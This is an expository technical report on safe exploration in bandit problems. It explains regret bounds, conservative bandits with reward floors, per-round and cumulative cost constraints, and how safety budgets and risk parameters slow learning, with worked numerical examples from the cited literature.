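# Safe exploration in bandit problems: how safety budgets and risk parameters slow learning

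## Bandits, regret and what it means to explore safely

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among several actions, or arms, in which the agent sees the result only of the action it takes. The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the problem arose from the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while doing as little harm as possible to patients. A website that picks headlines or a shop that sets prices faces the same problem. The agent has to explore, by trying arms it knows little about, and exploit, by playing the arm that looks best so far, but it usually can't do both in the same round.

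Safe exploration adds a requirement that the agent must meet while it learns. A hospital may have to keep side effects below a limit, and a company testing a new website may have to avoid losing more than a tenth of its revenue. The agent does not know beforehand which actions meet the requirement, and often the only way to find out is to try them. The requirement therefore lowers the exploration rate, which is how much information the agent gathers about untested actions per round. The size of this effect depends on the requirement's exact wording, and requirements that sound alike can differ greatly in what they allow.

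### Regret and the upper confidence bound rule

The basic model has K arms and T rounds. Each arm a pays rewards between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution whose mean, r(a), the agent does not know. In round t the agent picks an arm aₜ and observes one reward from it. If r⋆ is the highest mean among the arms, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·r⋆ − [r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_T)].

Regret is the reward lost compared with playing the best arm from the start. It equals the number of times the agent plays each arm multiplied by that arm's gap, Δ(a) = r⋆ − r(a), summed over all arms. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T when the agent keeps playing worse arms at a steady rate. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round goes to zero.

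To learn which arm is best, the agent needs to know how far to trust an average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, supplies the answer. After n trials of an arm, the observed average lies within

√(2 log T / n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴ (log is the natural logarithm). Adding up the chances of error over all arms and all values of n still leaves a probability of at least 1 − 2/T² that every such interval is correct at once. The upper end of the interval is the optimistic estimate of an arm's reward and the lower end the pessimistic one. For a cost the two swap places.

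The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. For example, with T = 10,000, suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.60 after 800 trials, which gives a radius of 0.15 and an upper bound of 0.75. Arm B has an average of only 0.50, but after 200 trials its radius is 0.30 and its upper bound is 0.80, so the agent plays B. If B's average stays at 0.50, its upper bound falls below A's at the 291st trial, and the agent returns to A. B gets the 91 extra trials because its average reward is still uncertain.

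The same reasoning gives the regret bound. Suppose all the intervals are correct and the agent plays an inferior arm a that it has already played n times. The upper bound of a must be at least r⋆, since the best arm's upper bound is at least that high. But it is also at most r(a) plus twice the radius, so Δ(a) ≤ 2√(2 log T / n), which rearranges to n ≤ 8 log T / Δ(a)². Each play adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the arm adds at most about 8 log T / Δ(a) in all, and the total regret is at most of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms.

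That bound is useful when the gaps are wide, but not when one of them is close to zero. We can get a bound that holds for any gaps by splitting the arms at a cutoff x. Arms with gaps below x add at most xT to the regret in total, because each round with such an arm loses less than x. The other arms add at most about K log T / x. The two amounts are equal at x = √(K log T / T), which gives regret of order √(KT log T). Refined algorithms remove the logarithm, and no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT) across all problems. These two rates, √(KT) in the worst case and log T for fixed gaps, are the standard for an agent with no safety requirement.

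Both rates depend on the agent being free to choose arms based on the data so far. An algorithm that instead tests every arm a preset number of times and then commits to the one that performed best has a worst-case regret bound of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. This gap comes entirely from exploring on a fixed schedule, since the algorithm has no safety requirement.

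### Requirements on the reward

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) remarks that safety has many definitions in this literature. One family puts a floor under the reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that already has a decent website and wants to test alternatives, but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The current website is the default arm, with mean reward r₀, and the requirement is

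r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·r₀·t for every round t.

Here α is the permitted shortfall, which is 0.1 in the example. The safety budget is the left side minus the right side, and each round on the default arm adds α·r₀ to it.

Under this rule, an agent that has performed well for a long time may then perform badly for many rounds. Let r₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so that the required average is 0.45. After 1,000 rounds on the default arm, the agent has earned 500, which is 50 more than required. It may then play an arm that earns nothing for 111 rounds in a row, since 500 is still more than 0.45 × 1,111. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) also notes that, in learning over repeated episodes, an agent that saves budget early and spends it later can satisfy the cumulative rule while single episodes fall below any useful minimum.

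Whether that is a fault depends on who bears the loss. A company that fears running out of cash cares about the running total, and Wu and colleagues wrote the rule for such a company. A patient who receives a worthless treatment does not benefit from the good results of the thousand patients before. For cases like the patient's, *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) applies the floor to each round separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same form, r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·r₀ in every round when the baseline is constant. In the example above, this permanently rules out the worthless arm, however large the surplus.

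The rule can apply either to mean rewards or to the rewards the agent actually receives. Wu and colleagues state both forms but mainly use means when they analyze random rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the rule to received rewards, so bad luck counts against the agent as much as a bad choice does. It also assumes that the default arm pays a known constant amount, which means that returning to that arm always restores the budget.

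### Requirements on the cost

In many problems, harm is separate from reward. For example, a drug can cure a disease but damage the liver. Each arm a then has a mean cost c(a) as well as a mean reward, and each play produces an observed cost Cₜ, the mean cost plus noise. The safety threshold τ is the highest cost allowed, but it can apply to several quantities.

The loosest limit applies only to the total used over all rounds. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) studies a model in which each arm uses one or more resources, each resource has a fixed budget, and play ends when the agent exceeds any budget. A shop with limited stock is the standard example. The model includes a null arm, which earns nothing and uses only time, so the agent can always sit out a round. Under such budgets, the best single arm may be a poor benchmark because a mix of arms can earn more. The textbook gives a case with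 two arms that both pay 1 per round, where each arm uses one unit of its own resource. If both budgets are B and there are 2B rounds, playing only one arm earns B before its resource runs out, while alternating earns 2B.

This is the right model for money or stock, but it is a weak limit on harm, for the reason already given for cumulative reward. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe how the agent can use low-cost rounds to offset high-cost actions later. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) give a two-arm example in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*. Arm 1 has mean reward 1/2 and mean cost 0, while arm 2 has mean reward 1 and mean cost 1. If the total cost over T = 10,000 rounds may not exceed 0.1·T, the best plan plays arm 2, the harmful one, in 1,000 rounds, and any algorithm with low regret has to play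 it nearly as often.

A much stricter requirement is that c(aₜ) ≤ τ in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, where δ is the failure probability. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study this version for drugs with side effects and for recommendations that get clicks but drive customers away. Past play does not affect what the agent may do next, so with τ = 0.1, arm 2 is forbidden in every round.

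Pacchiano and colleagues also study a relaxed version in which the agent chooses an arm at random and only the expected cost has to meet the threshold. If π(a) is the probability of playing arm a, the sum of π(a)·c(a) over all arms must be at most τ. This allows the agent to play the harmful arm, arm 2, some of the time. If it does so with probability 0.1, its expected cost is exactly 0.1 and it meets the threshold in every round. But over 10,000 rounds, it will play an arm with ten times the permitted cost about 1,000 times.

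The definition of regret adds to the problem because it compares the agent with the best permitted mixture, which earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 per round. An agent that never plays arm 2 earns 0.50 per round, so its regret reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to T. By this measure, the careful agent has failed to learn. Chen and colleagues object that a doctor who alternates between useless placebos and effective but harmful doses does not help the patients in a trial.

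Pacchiano and colleagues defend the relaxation by arguing that limits on each action are often too restrictive and give up too much reward. This is reasonable when costs add up and fall on one party. For example, a company that loses some of its app's users each month to annoying notifications probably cares about little besides the share it loses. The argument does not apply when each round involves a different person, or when the harm from one bad round cannot be repaired.

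All the rules so far are hard constraints, in the sense that the agent has to satisfy them throughout, or stop. A soft constraint lets the agent break the per-round limit as long as the total violation,

V(T) = max(0, c(a₁) − τ) + … + max(0, c(a_T) − τ),

grows more slowly than T. The maximum with zero matters. A very safe round adds zero to the sum and earns no credit against a later violation, so there is nothing to bank. Chen and colleagues build the penalty into the regret itself: each round costs whichever is larger, the reward lost or the excess of cost over the threshold. In their two-arm case with τ = 0.1, every play of arm 2 costs 0.9 however much reward it brings, and an agent with low regret must soon give it up. The agent may still harm someone on the way to finding out, which is the price of a rule that can work without any knowledge in advance.

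### When the mean is safe and the outcome is not

Every cost rule above except the knapsack budget applies to mean costs. An action whose mean cost is below τ can still often cost more than τ if its costs vary widely. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the toxicity of a full dose of a drug is normally distributed with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.5. The dose meets the requirement on the mean, but its toxicity exceeds τ in 42% of patients.

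Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, published in August 2026, put the limit on the realised cost. Their requirement is that in each round

P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the chance of a breach that the user will tolerate in that round. The agent sees a description X of the current patient and chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A known, increasing function g turns the dose into a strength of response, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The realised cost is g(dose) × (c(X) + noise), and the reward has the same form. A larger dose therefore raises both the mean cost and the spread around it, which is the situation in which a rule on the mean is least informative.

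The noise distribution is unknown, but the agent has a bound κ on its scale (for normal noise, the standard deviation will do). A dose then meets the requirement if

g(dose) × (c(X) + κ·√(2 log(1/ε))) ≤ τ.

The second term in the bracket is a safety allowance for noise. With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, it equals 1.52, so the response may be at most 0.5 / 1.92, or 26%, of the response at full dose. The rule on the mean would have allowed the full dose. If the noise is normal, the reduced dose breaches the threshold in about 0.1% of cases, well under the tolerated 1%, because the formula has to cover every noise distribution of the assumed scale.

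The agent does not know c(X) either, so it estimates the cost from past rounds. It uses the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for the cost and the optimistic end for the reward. Dragazis and Pacchiano distinguish errors in the estimate, which more data corrects, from large noise, which more data does not reduce and which can cause problems even when the estimate is accurate.

In simulations with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and 10,000 rounds per run, the algorithm breached the threshold in 0.02% of rounds. An algorithm that controlled only the expected cost did so in 23.9% of rounds at the lowest threshold and 13.2% at the highest. This compares two definitions of safety more than two algorithms, because the second algorithm was never meant to control realised costs. It does show that realised costs can often exceed the threshold even when the expected cost is controlled. The evidence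 is mostly synthetic, though, and the model is narrow, with a single dose to set and a response curve known in advance.

The regret bound for this algorithm is of order √T, with a factor that grows as τ shrinks, and ε does not appear in it. A stricter ε can still reduce the reward, because regret is measured against an ideal policy that knows the true parameters but has to obey the same rule. In the example, the agent and the ideal policy are both limited to 26% of the full response, so the regret does not include the reward that neither can collect.

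A tolerance per round also adds up over a run. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, it allows about 100 breaches. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) makes a related criticism of rules that require the chosen action to be safe with a fixed probability in each round. An ordinary bandit algorithm may try unsafe actions fewer times than the tolerance allows before it drops them. By that count it would, roughly speaking, pass even though it ignores safety.

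### Why strict safety needs a known safe action

The agent has no data in the first round, so if it must respect a limit τ on mean cost from the start, it needs an action it already knows to be safe. Pacchiano and colleagues call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" and assume an action with cost c₀ below τ and reward r₀. The distance s = τ − c₀ is the initial margin.

Even this is not enough when the arms are separate. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the agent has never tried a certain arm. The arm's mean cost is 0.3 in one possible world and 0.9 in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. The agent sees the same data in both worlds until it first tries the arm, so the probability that it ever does is the same in both. To be safe in the second world with probability 1 − δ, it must try the arm with probability at most δ. It will therefore almost never try the arm in the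 first world, where the arm is safe. If the arm is also the best in that world by a gap Δ, the regret is at least (1 − δ)·Δ·T, which grows linearly with T, as it would if the agent learned nothing.

A single trial would not settle whether an arm is safe. With the confidence radius from earlier and T = 10,000, an arm whose average cost stays at 0.30 needs 461 trials before the pessimistic estimate of its cost falls to 0.50. The agent would have to make those trials without proof that they were allowed. A UCB agent is drawn to unfamiliar arms because their confidence intervals are wide, and a strictly safe agent avoids them for the same reason.

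Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that the problem has no solution for plain K-armed bandits when the limit applies to each action's mean cost, because the agent learns nothing about the other arms by playing the safe one. One way around this is to relax the limit so that it applies to the average cost over a random choice of arm, which lets the agent play an unknown arm with small probability. The other is to assume some structure that links the actions, such as a cost that changes linearly as the agent moves away from the safe action. The agent can then take a small step that is certain to be safe and learn about larger ones from it.

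If the agent doesn't know the safe action's reward and cost, it can estimate both by playing that action for a while. According to Pacchiano and colleagues, the regret from this preliminary phase is of order log(T/δ) times the larger of (1 − r₀)/s² and 1/(1 − r₀). For r₀ = 0.5, the first quantity is 50 when the margin s is 0.1, and 5,000 when it is 0.01. Measurement doesn't help if the margin is zero, because any step towards an uncertain action might then cross the threshold.

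Dragazis and Pacchiano do not require a separately supplied safe action, but their model still builds in prior knowledge of one. A dose of zero has no cost because g(0) = 0, and the assumed bounds on noise and mean cost allow a slightly higher dose. If the mean cost at full dose is at most 1, the earlier numbers allow a first dose with 20% of the full response, before the agent has seen any patients. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (November 2026) keeps the older assumption of a known baseline action that lies strictly below every limit. The default arm serves the same purpose under the reward rule of Wu and colleagues, since the agent can always return to it. Gangrade and Saligrama point out that soft constraints require no such action, because the agent is allowed to find the boundary by crossing it.

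### Notation

Authors use different letters for the same quantities and, more confusingly, the same letters for different quantities. This report uses the notation in the left-hand columns.

| Quantity | Symbol | Usage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | T | n in Wu and colleagues; N in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* |
| Permitted shortfall in reward | α | α is the cost threshold in Chen and colleagues and the dose in Dragazis and Pacchiano |
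| Safety threshold on cost | τ | α in Gangrade and Saligrama |
| Reward and cost of the safe action | r₀, c₀ | μ₀ for the default arm's reward in Wu and colleagues |
| Initial margin, τ − c₀ | s | Γ in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*; in Chen and colleagues Γ is the distance of an unsafe arm above the threshold |
| Largest margin of any available strategy (Slater margin) | ρ | the maximum of Γ(a) over actions in Gangrade and Saligrama |
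| Failure probability over the whole run | δ | δ′ for estimation error in Dragazis and Pacchiano, whose δ is the per-round tolerance ε |

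## The safety budget: earning the right to explore

Wu and colleagues proposed a floor on the agent's total reward. The agent can try an arm without any evidence that it is good, as long as its safety budget can cover the loss if the arm yields nothing. The safety budget is the reward so far minus the required minimum, and it must never fall below zero. Each default round adds α·r₀ to the budget, while a round on any other arm a adds r(a) − (1 − α)·r₀, which is negative if the arm yields less than the per-round minimum. Below, K is the number of arms other than the default.

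### Conservative UCB, step by step

The agent cannot compute its budget exactly, because it does not know the mean rewards of the arms it has played. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues designed for this problem, works with a pessimistic version of the budget. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every arm's mean reward. The pessimistic estimate never goes below 0, the lowest possible mean. For a default arm with a known mean, both estimates equal r₀.
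2. It proposes the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, as ordinary UCB would.
3. It values every past play, and the proposed one, at the arm's current pessimistic estimate. From the total it subtracts (1 − α)·r₀·t.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals are correct at once. When they are, the true budget is at least as large as the pessimistic one, so the agent stays above the floor in every round.

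Suppose the default arm has a known mean of 0.5 and there is one other arm, which the agent has never tried. Its pessimistic value is 0 and its optimistic value is high, so the agent proposes it from the first round onwards. After t − 1 rounds on the default arm, the agent can afford the trial if

0.5·(t − 1) + 0 ≥ (1 − α)·0.5·t,

which simplifies to t ≥ 1/α. The first trial therefore comes in round 10 for α = 0.1 and in round 100 for α = 0.01. The default arm's mean cancels out, because a better default arm adds more to the budget in each round but also makes a failed trial more expensive.

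The agent must also wait for later trials, because it cannot make the n-th trial before round n/α while the new arm's pessimistic estimate is 0. With the confidence radius from the previous section and T = 10,000, an arm whose average reward stays at 0.6 needs 52 trials before its pessimistic estimate rises above 0. The 52nd trial comes in round 520 for α = 0.1 and in round 5,200 for α = 0.01, even though the arm is better than the default the whole time.

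After that, the new arm begins to pay for itself. Whenever its pessimistic estimate rises, the agent revalues all its earlier trials at the new figure, and the budget grows without another round on the default arm. Eventually the agent no longer needs the default arm at all, provided the run is long enough:

| α | First trial of the new arm | Default plays in 10,000 rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
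| 0.1 | round 10 | about 620 | 62 |
| 0.01 | round 100 | about 8,800 | 880 |
| 0.001 | round 1,000 | 9,990 | 999 |

An ordinary UCB agent would play the new arm in every round of this example and have no regret, so the regret in the table comes entirely from the floor. At α = 0.001, the agent tries the new arm only ten times in 10,000 rounds and does hardly better than an agent that never explores, whose regret would be 1,000.

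An agent that does not know r₀ must estimate it along with the other means. A higher r₀ raises the floor by more than it raises the agent's own earnings from the default arm, except when the agent has played that arm so often that it meets the floor anyway. The cautious choice is therefore to use the optimistic estimate of r₀ in the budget. Wu and colleagues show that the regret bound keeps the same order with this change.

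### Saving up first, or saving as needed

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays only the default arm until it has saved enough to cover the largest total loss that ordinary UCB could incur over the whole run. That loss is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms. The method then switches to ordinary UCB for good. It saves α·r₀ per round, so the saving takes about √(KT)/(α·r₀) rounds. The agent may lose a substantial amount of reward in each of them, so the worst-case regret is also of order √(KT)/(α·r₀).

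For Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues prove regret of at most order

√(KTL) + KL/(α·r₀),

where L is a logarithmic term in K, T and 1/δ. The first part is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the floor. Take K = 4, α = 0.1, r₀ = 0.5 and a million rounds, and leave out constants and logarithms. Ordinary UCB then has regret of 2,000. BudgetFirst multiplies this by 20, which gives 40,000, while Conservative UCB adds 80 to it. (Under limits on cost, the price of safety often multiplies the regret even for good algorithms.)

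BudgetFirst does badly because it builds up a budget for losses far in the future, when the agent will usually have found a better arm and no longer need that budget. It also requires T in advance. With the same numbers, a run of fewer than about 1,600 rounds would end before BudgetFirst had finished building its budget.

### Bounding the number of default plays

To see why the price is only an added term, consider the last round in which a Conservative UCB agent falls back on the default arm. By then it has played the default arm N₀ times and each other arm a N(a) times. It falls back because the pessimistic budget would be negative, and rearranging that condition gives

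α·r₀·N₀ < 1 + the sum over arms of N(a)·[(1 − α)·r₀ − pessimistic estimate of r(a)].

The left side is what the default plays have saved. Apart from the 1, the right side is the largest loss from past trials that is consistent with the data. An upper bound on that loss therefore also bounds N₀.

If the confidence intervals are correct, the pessimistic estimate lies at most 2√(L/N(a)) below the true mean. Each arm then contributes at most

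N(a)·[(1 − α)·r₀ − r(a)] + 2√(L·N(a)).

For an arm that yields more than the floor, the bracket is negative, so the first part falls in proportion to the number of trials while the second grows only with its square root. The sum therefore rises to a peak of L/(r(a) − (1 − α)·r₀) and then falls. For an arm that yields less than the floor, the bracket is positive and the sum would keep growing, but the UCB rule stops proposing such an arm after about 4L/Δ(a)² trials, which limits its contribution to order L/Δ(a).

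The default arm's gap is Δ₀ = r⋆ − r₀. The two cases together limit each arm's contribution to order L divided by the larger of Δ(a) and Δ₀ − Δ(a). That larger value is at least Δ₀/2, so K arms contribute at most order KL/Δ₀, and N₀ is at most of order KL/(α·r₀·Δ₀). Each default play adds Δ₀ to the regret, so Δ₀ cancels and the total regret from default plays is at most of order KL/(α·r₀).

The cancellation reflects a trade-off. When the default arm is nearly the best, the agent needs longer to confirm that another arm is better, but it loses less reward each time it plays the default. If the new arm in the earlier example has an average reward of 0.51 instead of 0.6, the agent plays the default arm about 1,540 times instead of 620 at α = 0.1, but its regret falls from 62 to 15.

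### The lower bound

No algorithm can avoid this price altogether. Wu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that respects the floor there are arms on which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)·α·r₀) and √(KT)/√(16e + 8),

where 16e + 8 is about 51.5. This holds even if the agent knows r₀.

The argument considers K + 1 possible worlds. In one, every new arm has a mean reward Δ below the default's. In each of the other K, a different new arm has a mean reward Δ above the default's, and the rest remain Δ below. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 1/(4Δ²) trials of an arm to tell whether it is better or worse than the default. If all the new arms are worse, each trial loses Δ on average, so testing all K arms loses about K/(4Δ) in total.

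The floor allows the agent to fall at most α·r₀·T behind the default arm over the whole run. At Δ = K/(4·α·r₀·T), proper testing would use up this entire allowance, so the agent must undertest at least one arm. If that arm is the good one, the agent loses about Δ per round for T rounds, or K/(4·α·r₀) before the proof's other constants. This loss doesn't depend on T, because a longer run lets the agent detect smaller differences but also gives an undetected difference more time to add up.

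For K = 4, α = 0.001 and r₀ = 0.5, the first expression is 155 and stays larger than the second until roughly 310,000 rounds. For α = 0.01, the second overtakes it at about 3,100 rounds. For α = 0.1, this happens at about 31 rounds, which is too few for the theorem to apply. If a company can give up a tenth of its revenue while it learns, the floor will therefore add little regret in the long run compared with ordinary learning. If it can give up only a thousandth, the floor may account for most of its regret for years.

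The proof uses the floor only at the end of the run, so the same lower bound applies whether the agent must be above the floor in every round or only in the final one.

### Simulations and the cost of loose accounting

The difference between the two requirements does show on easier problems. Wu and colleagues simulated a default arm with mean 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse arms at 0.4, with about 4,000 runs for each setting and δ = 1/T. They varied α from 0 to 1 with T fixed at 10,000, and varied T with α fixed at 0.1. Conservative UCB did worse relative to ordinary UCB as α approached 0, but at α = 0.1 it was nearly as good in long runs. Not knowing r₀ made little difference.

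They also tested Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that requires r₀ as an input and guarantees the floor only in the final round. It explored early and had much lower regret, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds. The experiment used only one set of five arms, so it doesn't show how much regret the safety constraint adds in other problems.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested a version of Conservative UCB that checks the safety budget with the arms' true means but still has to learn which arm to play. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. In that test, the safety floor itself hardly slowed learning, and most of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from its low estimate of how much budget it had already earned.

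Their own algorithm replaces the sum of pessimistic estimates with the rewards the agent has received, minus an allowance for luck that grows with the square root of the number of trials. It also lets the agent pick the most promising arm that fits within the safety budget. Conservative UCB, by contrast, returns to the default arm whenever the top candidate is too risky, even if another new arm would fit within the budget and be informative.

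Garcelon and colleagues tested these changes on 70 problems, each with ten arms, yes-or-no rewards and the fourth-best arm as the default. They set α to 0.05 and ran each problem 40 times for a million rounds. Even on the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, the new budget check alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and the two together by just over 51%. The worst-case regret bound keeps the same order. For separate arms, Conservative UCB had left little room for improvement because it already matches the lower bound up to a logarithm.

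### Counting the rewards actually received

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* gives a safety guarantee that holds with certainty, so it doesn't need δ. Its method, GenCB, adds up the rewards received so far and assumes the next reward will be 0. If the total would still be above the floor, the agent follows an ordinary bandit algorithm for that round. Otherwise, it plays the default arm. Since no reward can be below 0, the total never falls below the floor.

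The first trial still has to wait until round 1/α, but later ones can follow much sooner. If every trial in the earlier example gave a reward of exactly 0.6, a GenCB agent with α = 0.1 would play the default arm nine times and then never again, while a Conservative UCB agent would play it about 620 times. Real rewards vary, and a run of low ones sends the GenCB agent back to the default arm for a while.

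The proof shows that GenCB adds only a fixed amount to the regret of the ordinary algorithm, however long the run. For separate arms, and up to a squared logarithm, this amount is of order

H·Δ₀/(α·r₀·(Δ₀ + α·r₀)),

where H is the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms. The corresponding term for Conservative UCB grows with log T. However, H becomes very large when two arms are nearly tied, so neither bound is always the smaller. In simulations with 24 to 144 arms, a default arm at 0.7 and the other means evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2, GenCB had clearly lower regret because it played the default arm less often.

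The certainty applies only to the money in hand. A poor arm may pay well at first by luck, and the agent can then spend the winnings on more trials of it. This kind of certainty suits a company with debts, since its creditors do not care whether the revenue came from luck or good decisions.

### When the best action depends on the situation

A company choosing advertisements sees a different visitor each time, and the best advertisement changes with the visitor. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) study this case in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. They assume that each action has d known features and that its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights the agent does not know. The baseline is now a policy, such as the company's current way of choosing advertisements, and the floor is 1 − α times the policy's total mean reward so far.

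The agent uses the data to work out which sets of weights are still plausible. It proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights and plays it only if the total would stay above the floor under the least favourable ones. Trying one action also gives information about others that share its features. The reward lost because of the floor therefore depends on d and not on the number of actions, which may be infinite.

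Let r_min be the baseline's lowest mean reward in any round, and let Δ_min and Δ_max be its smallest and largest gaps to the best action. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the proof limits the added regret to

d²·Δ_max/(α·r_min·(Δ_min + α·r_min)).

If the gap is the same in every round, this is at most d²/(α·r_min), which has the same form as the corresponding term for separate arms. But if a baseline is perfect for some visitors and poor for others, Δ_min is 0 and the bound rises to d²·Δ_max/(α·r_min)². With α = 0.01, the extra factor of 1/α is 100.

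Kazerouni and colleagues present the added term as an improvement on the earlier result because it does not grow with T. But the term contains log(1/δ), and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* points out that the usual choice of δ = 1/T brings the dependence on T back. In simulations with 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline, ordinary linear UCB was below the floor in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially for small α, while the conservative version never was.

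Garcelon and colleagues' tighter accounting also helps here, because its allowance for luck applies to a single running total and so does not grow with the number of features. In a test on 19,181 people's ratings of 40 jokes, with α = 0.01, their algorithm had less than half the regret of Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm.

Garcelon and colleagues also consider a manager who checks the total only every M rounds. Between checks, the agent can count on the surplus it would earn by returning to the baseline until the next check, so it can start exploring sooner. The extra regret due to the floor disappears from their bound if M is large enough, on the order of d²/α³. For d = 4 and α = 0.1, that is 16,000 rounds before constants and logarithms are included. This is consistent with the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, because over that many rounds ordinary learning causes more regret than the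 floor does. If the checks can come at any time, the agent has to stay above the floor in every round.

### Models without confidence intervals

It is hard to determine which of a neural network's predictions are still plausible given the data, so *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) does not use confidence intervals. A model predicts the cost of each of K actions, and the agent draws one at random, with lower probabilities for actions with higher predicted costs. It plays that action only if the total predicted cost, plus a safety allowance, is at most 1 + α times the total cost of the baseline. With a neural network, regret is of order √(KT) + K/α, ignoring logarithms. As in the linear case, 1/α becomes 1/α² if the baseline is sometimes as good as the best action.

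Stating the rule in terms of cost changes how the quality of the baseline affects the budget. A baseline with mean cost c₀ adds α·c₀ to the budget per round, so an excellent baseline adds almost nothing. If the agent assumes that an untested action has the maximum cost of 1, it has to wait until round (1 − c₀)/(α·c₀) to try one. For α = 0.1, this is round 10 if c₀ is 0.5, but round 190 if c₀ is 0.05.

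The safety allowance in the proof is also very large. With δ = 0.01, it is at least 423 after 100 trials, although the total cost of those trials cannot exceed 100. For at least the first 1,800 trials or so, the check is stricter than assuming the maximum cost for every trial. The theorem shows how regret grows in very long runs but gives little idea of how soon an agent could begin to explore.

### When an opponent sets the rewards

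All these results assume that each action's mean reward stays the same over time. In the adversarial version of the problem, the rewards may follow any sequence, including one an opponent designed to mislead the agent. Regret then compares the agent with the single arm that did best in hindsight. Wu and colleagues keep the default arm's reward fixed at r₀. Their agent runs a standard adversarial algorithm whenever a reward of 0 would keep it within its safety budget, and otherwise it plays the default arm.

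The proved added regret is larger when an adversary chooses the rewards. After t rounds, a good adversarial algorithm may be behind by an amount of order √(Kt), while the safety floor allows a loss of α·r₀·t. The allowed loss exceeds the possible loss only after around t = K/(α·r₀)² rounds. Until then, the adversary may be able to force the agent back to the default arm repeatedly, with the agent losing up to 1 per round. The added regret is therefore of order K/(α·r₀)², which is 1,600 for K = 4, α = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.5, compared with 80 when rewards come from fixed distributions.

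For a run of a million rounds with δ = 0.01, the added term exceeds 100 million once its constants and logarithms are included, so the bound is uninformative. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the square reflects a real difficulty in the problem or a weakness in the algorithm or the proof.

### Why watching is cheaper than trying

The agent's total loss against the default arm can grow with time under the floor, up to α·r₀·T. A stricter company might want a fixed limit on that loss, however long the run. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that if an algorithm's worst-case regret against one favoured arm is B, its worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order KT/B, where K is the total number of arms. Lowering B therefore raises this minimum. For random rewards, some algorithms come within constants and a factor of log K of this lower bound.

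With five arms and a million rounds, an algorithm that treats all arms equally has regret of order 2,200 against each. Reducing B to 100 for one arm raises the regret against another to order 50,000. If B stays fixed as the number of rounds T grows, the regret against the other arm grows in proportion to T, as it would if the agent learned nothing.

The reason is the same as in the earlier lower bound. An agent that may lose at most B on tests cannot detect an improvement much smaller than K/B, and missing one of that size for T rounds adds KT/B to its regret. Setting B to α·r₀·T, the loss that the floor allows, gives K/(α·r₀), which is again the extra regret due to the floor. With a percentage floor, this extra regret does not grow with T because the allowed loss grows in proportion to T.

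None of this applies under full information, where the agent sees the rewards of all the actions in every round, including those it did not choose. The agent can then learn about the alternatives while it keeps playing the baseline. It can limit its regret against the baseline to a constant, with almost no increase in its regret against the best action.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, that does nearly this. It mixes the baseline with Hedge, a standard method that gives more weight to actions with better records. Suppose Hedge can fall at most R behind the best action. The agent first gives Hedge a weight of about 1/R, so the mixture can fall at most about 1 behind the baseline. If the baseline falls 2R behind the best action, Hedge has beaten the baseline by at least R, and the mixture has gained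 about 1 on the baseline.

The agent then restarts Hedge with double the weight. It now risks losing 2, but it has already gained 1. If this phase also goes well, the agent has gained 3 in total and next risks 4. Its net loss against the baseline therefore never exceeds about 1.

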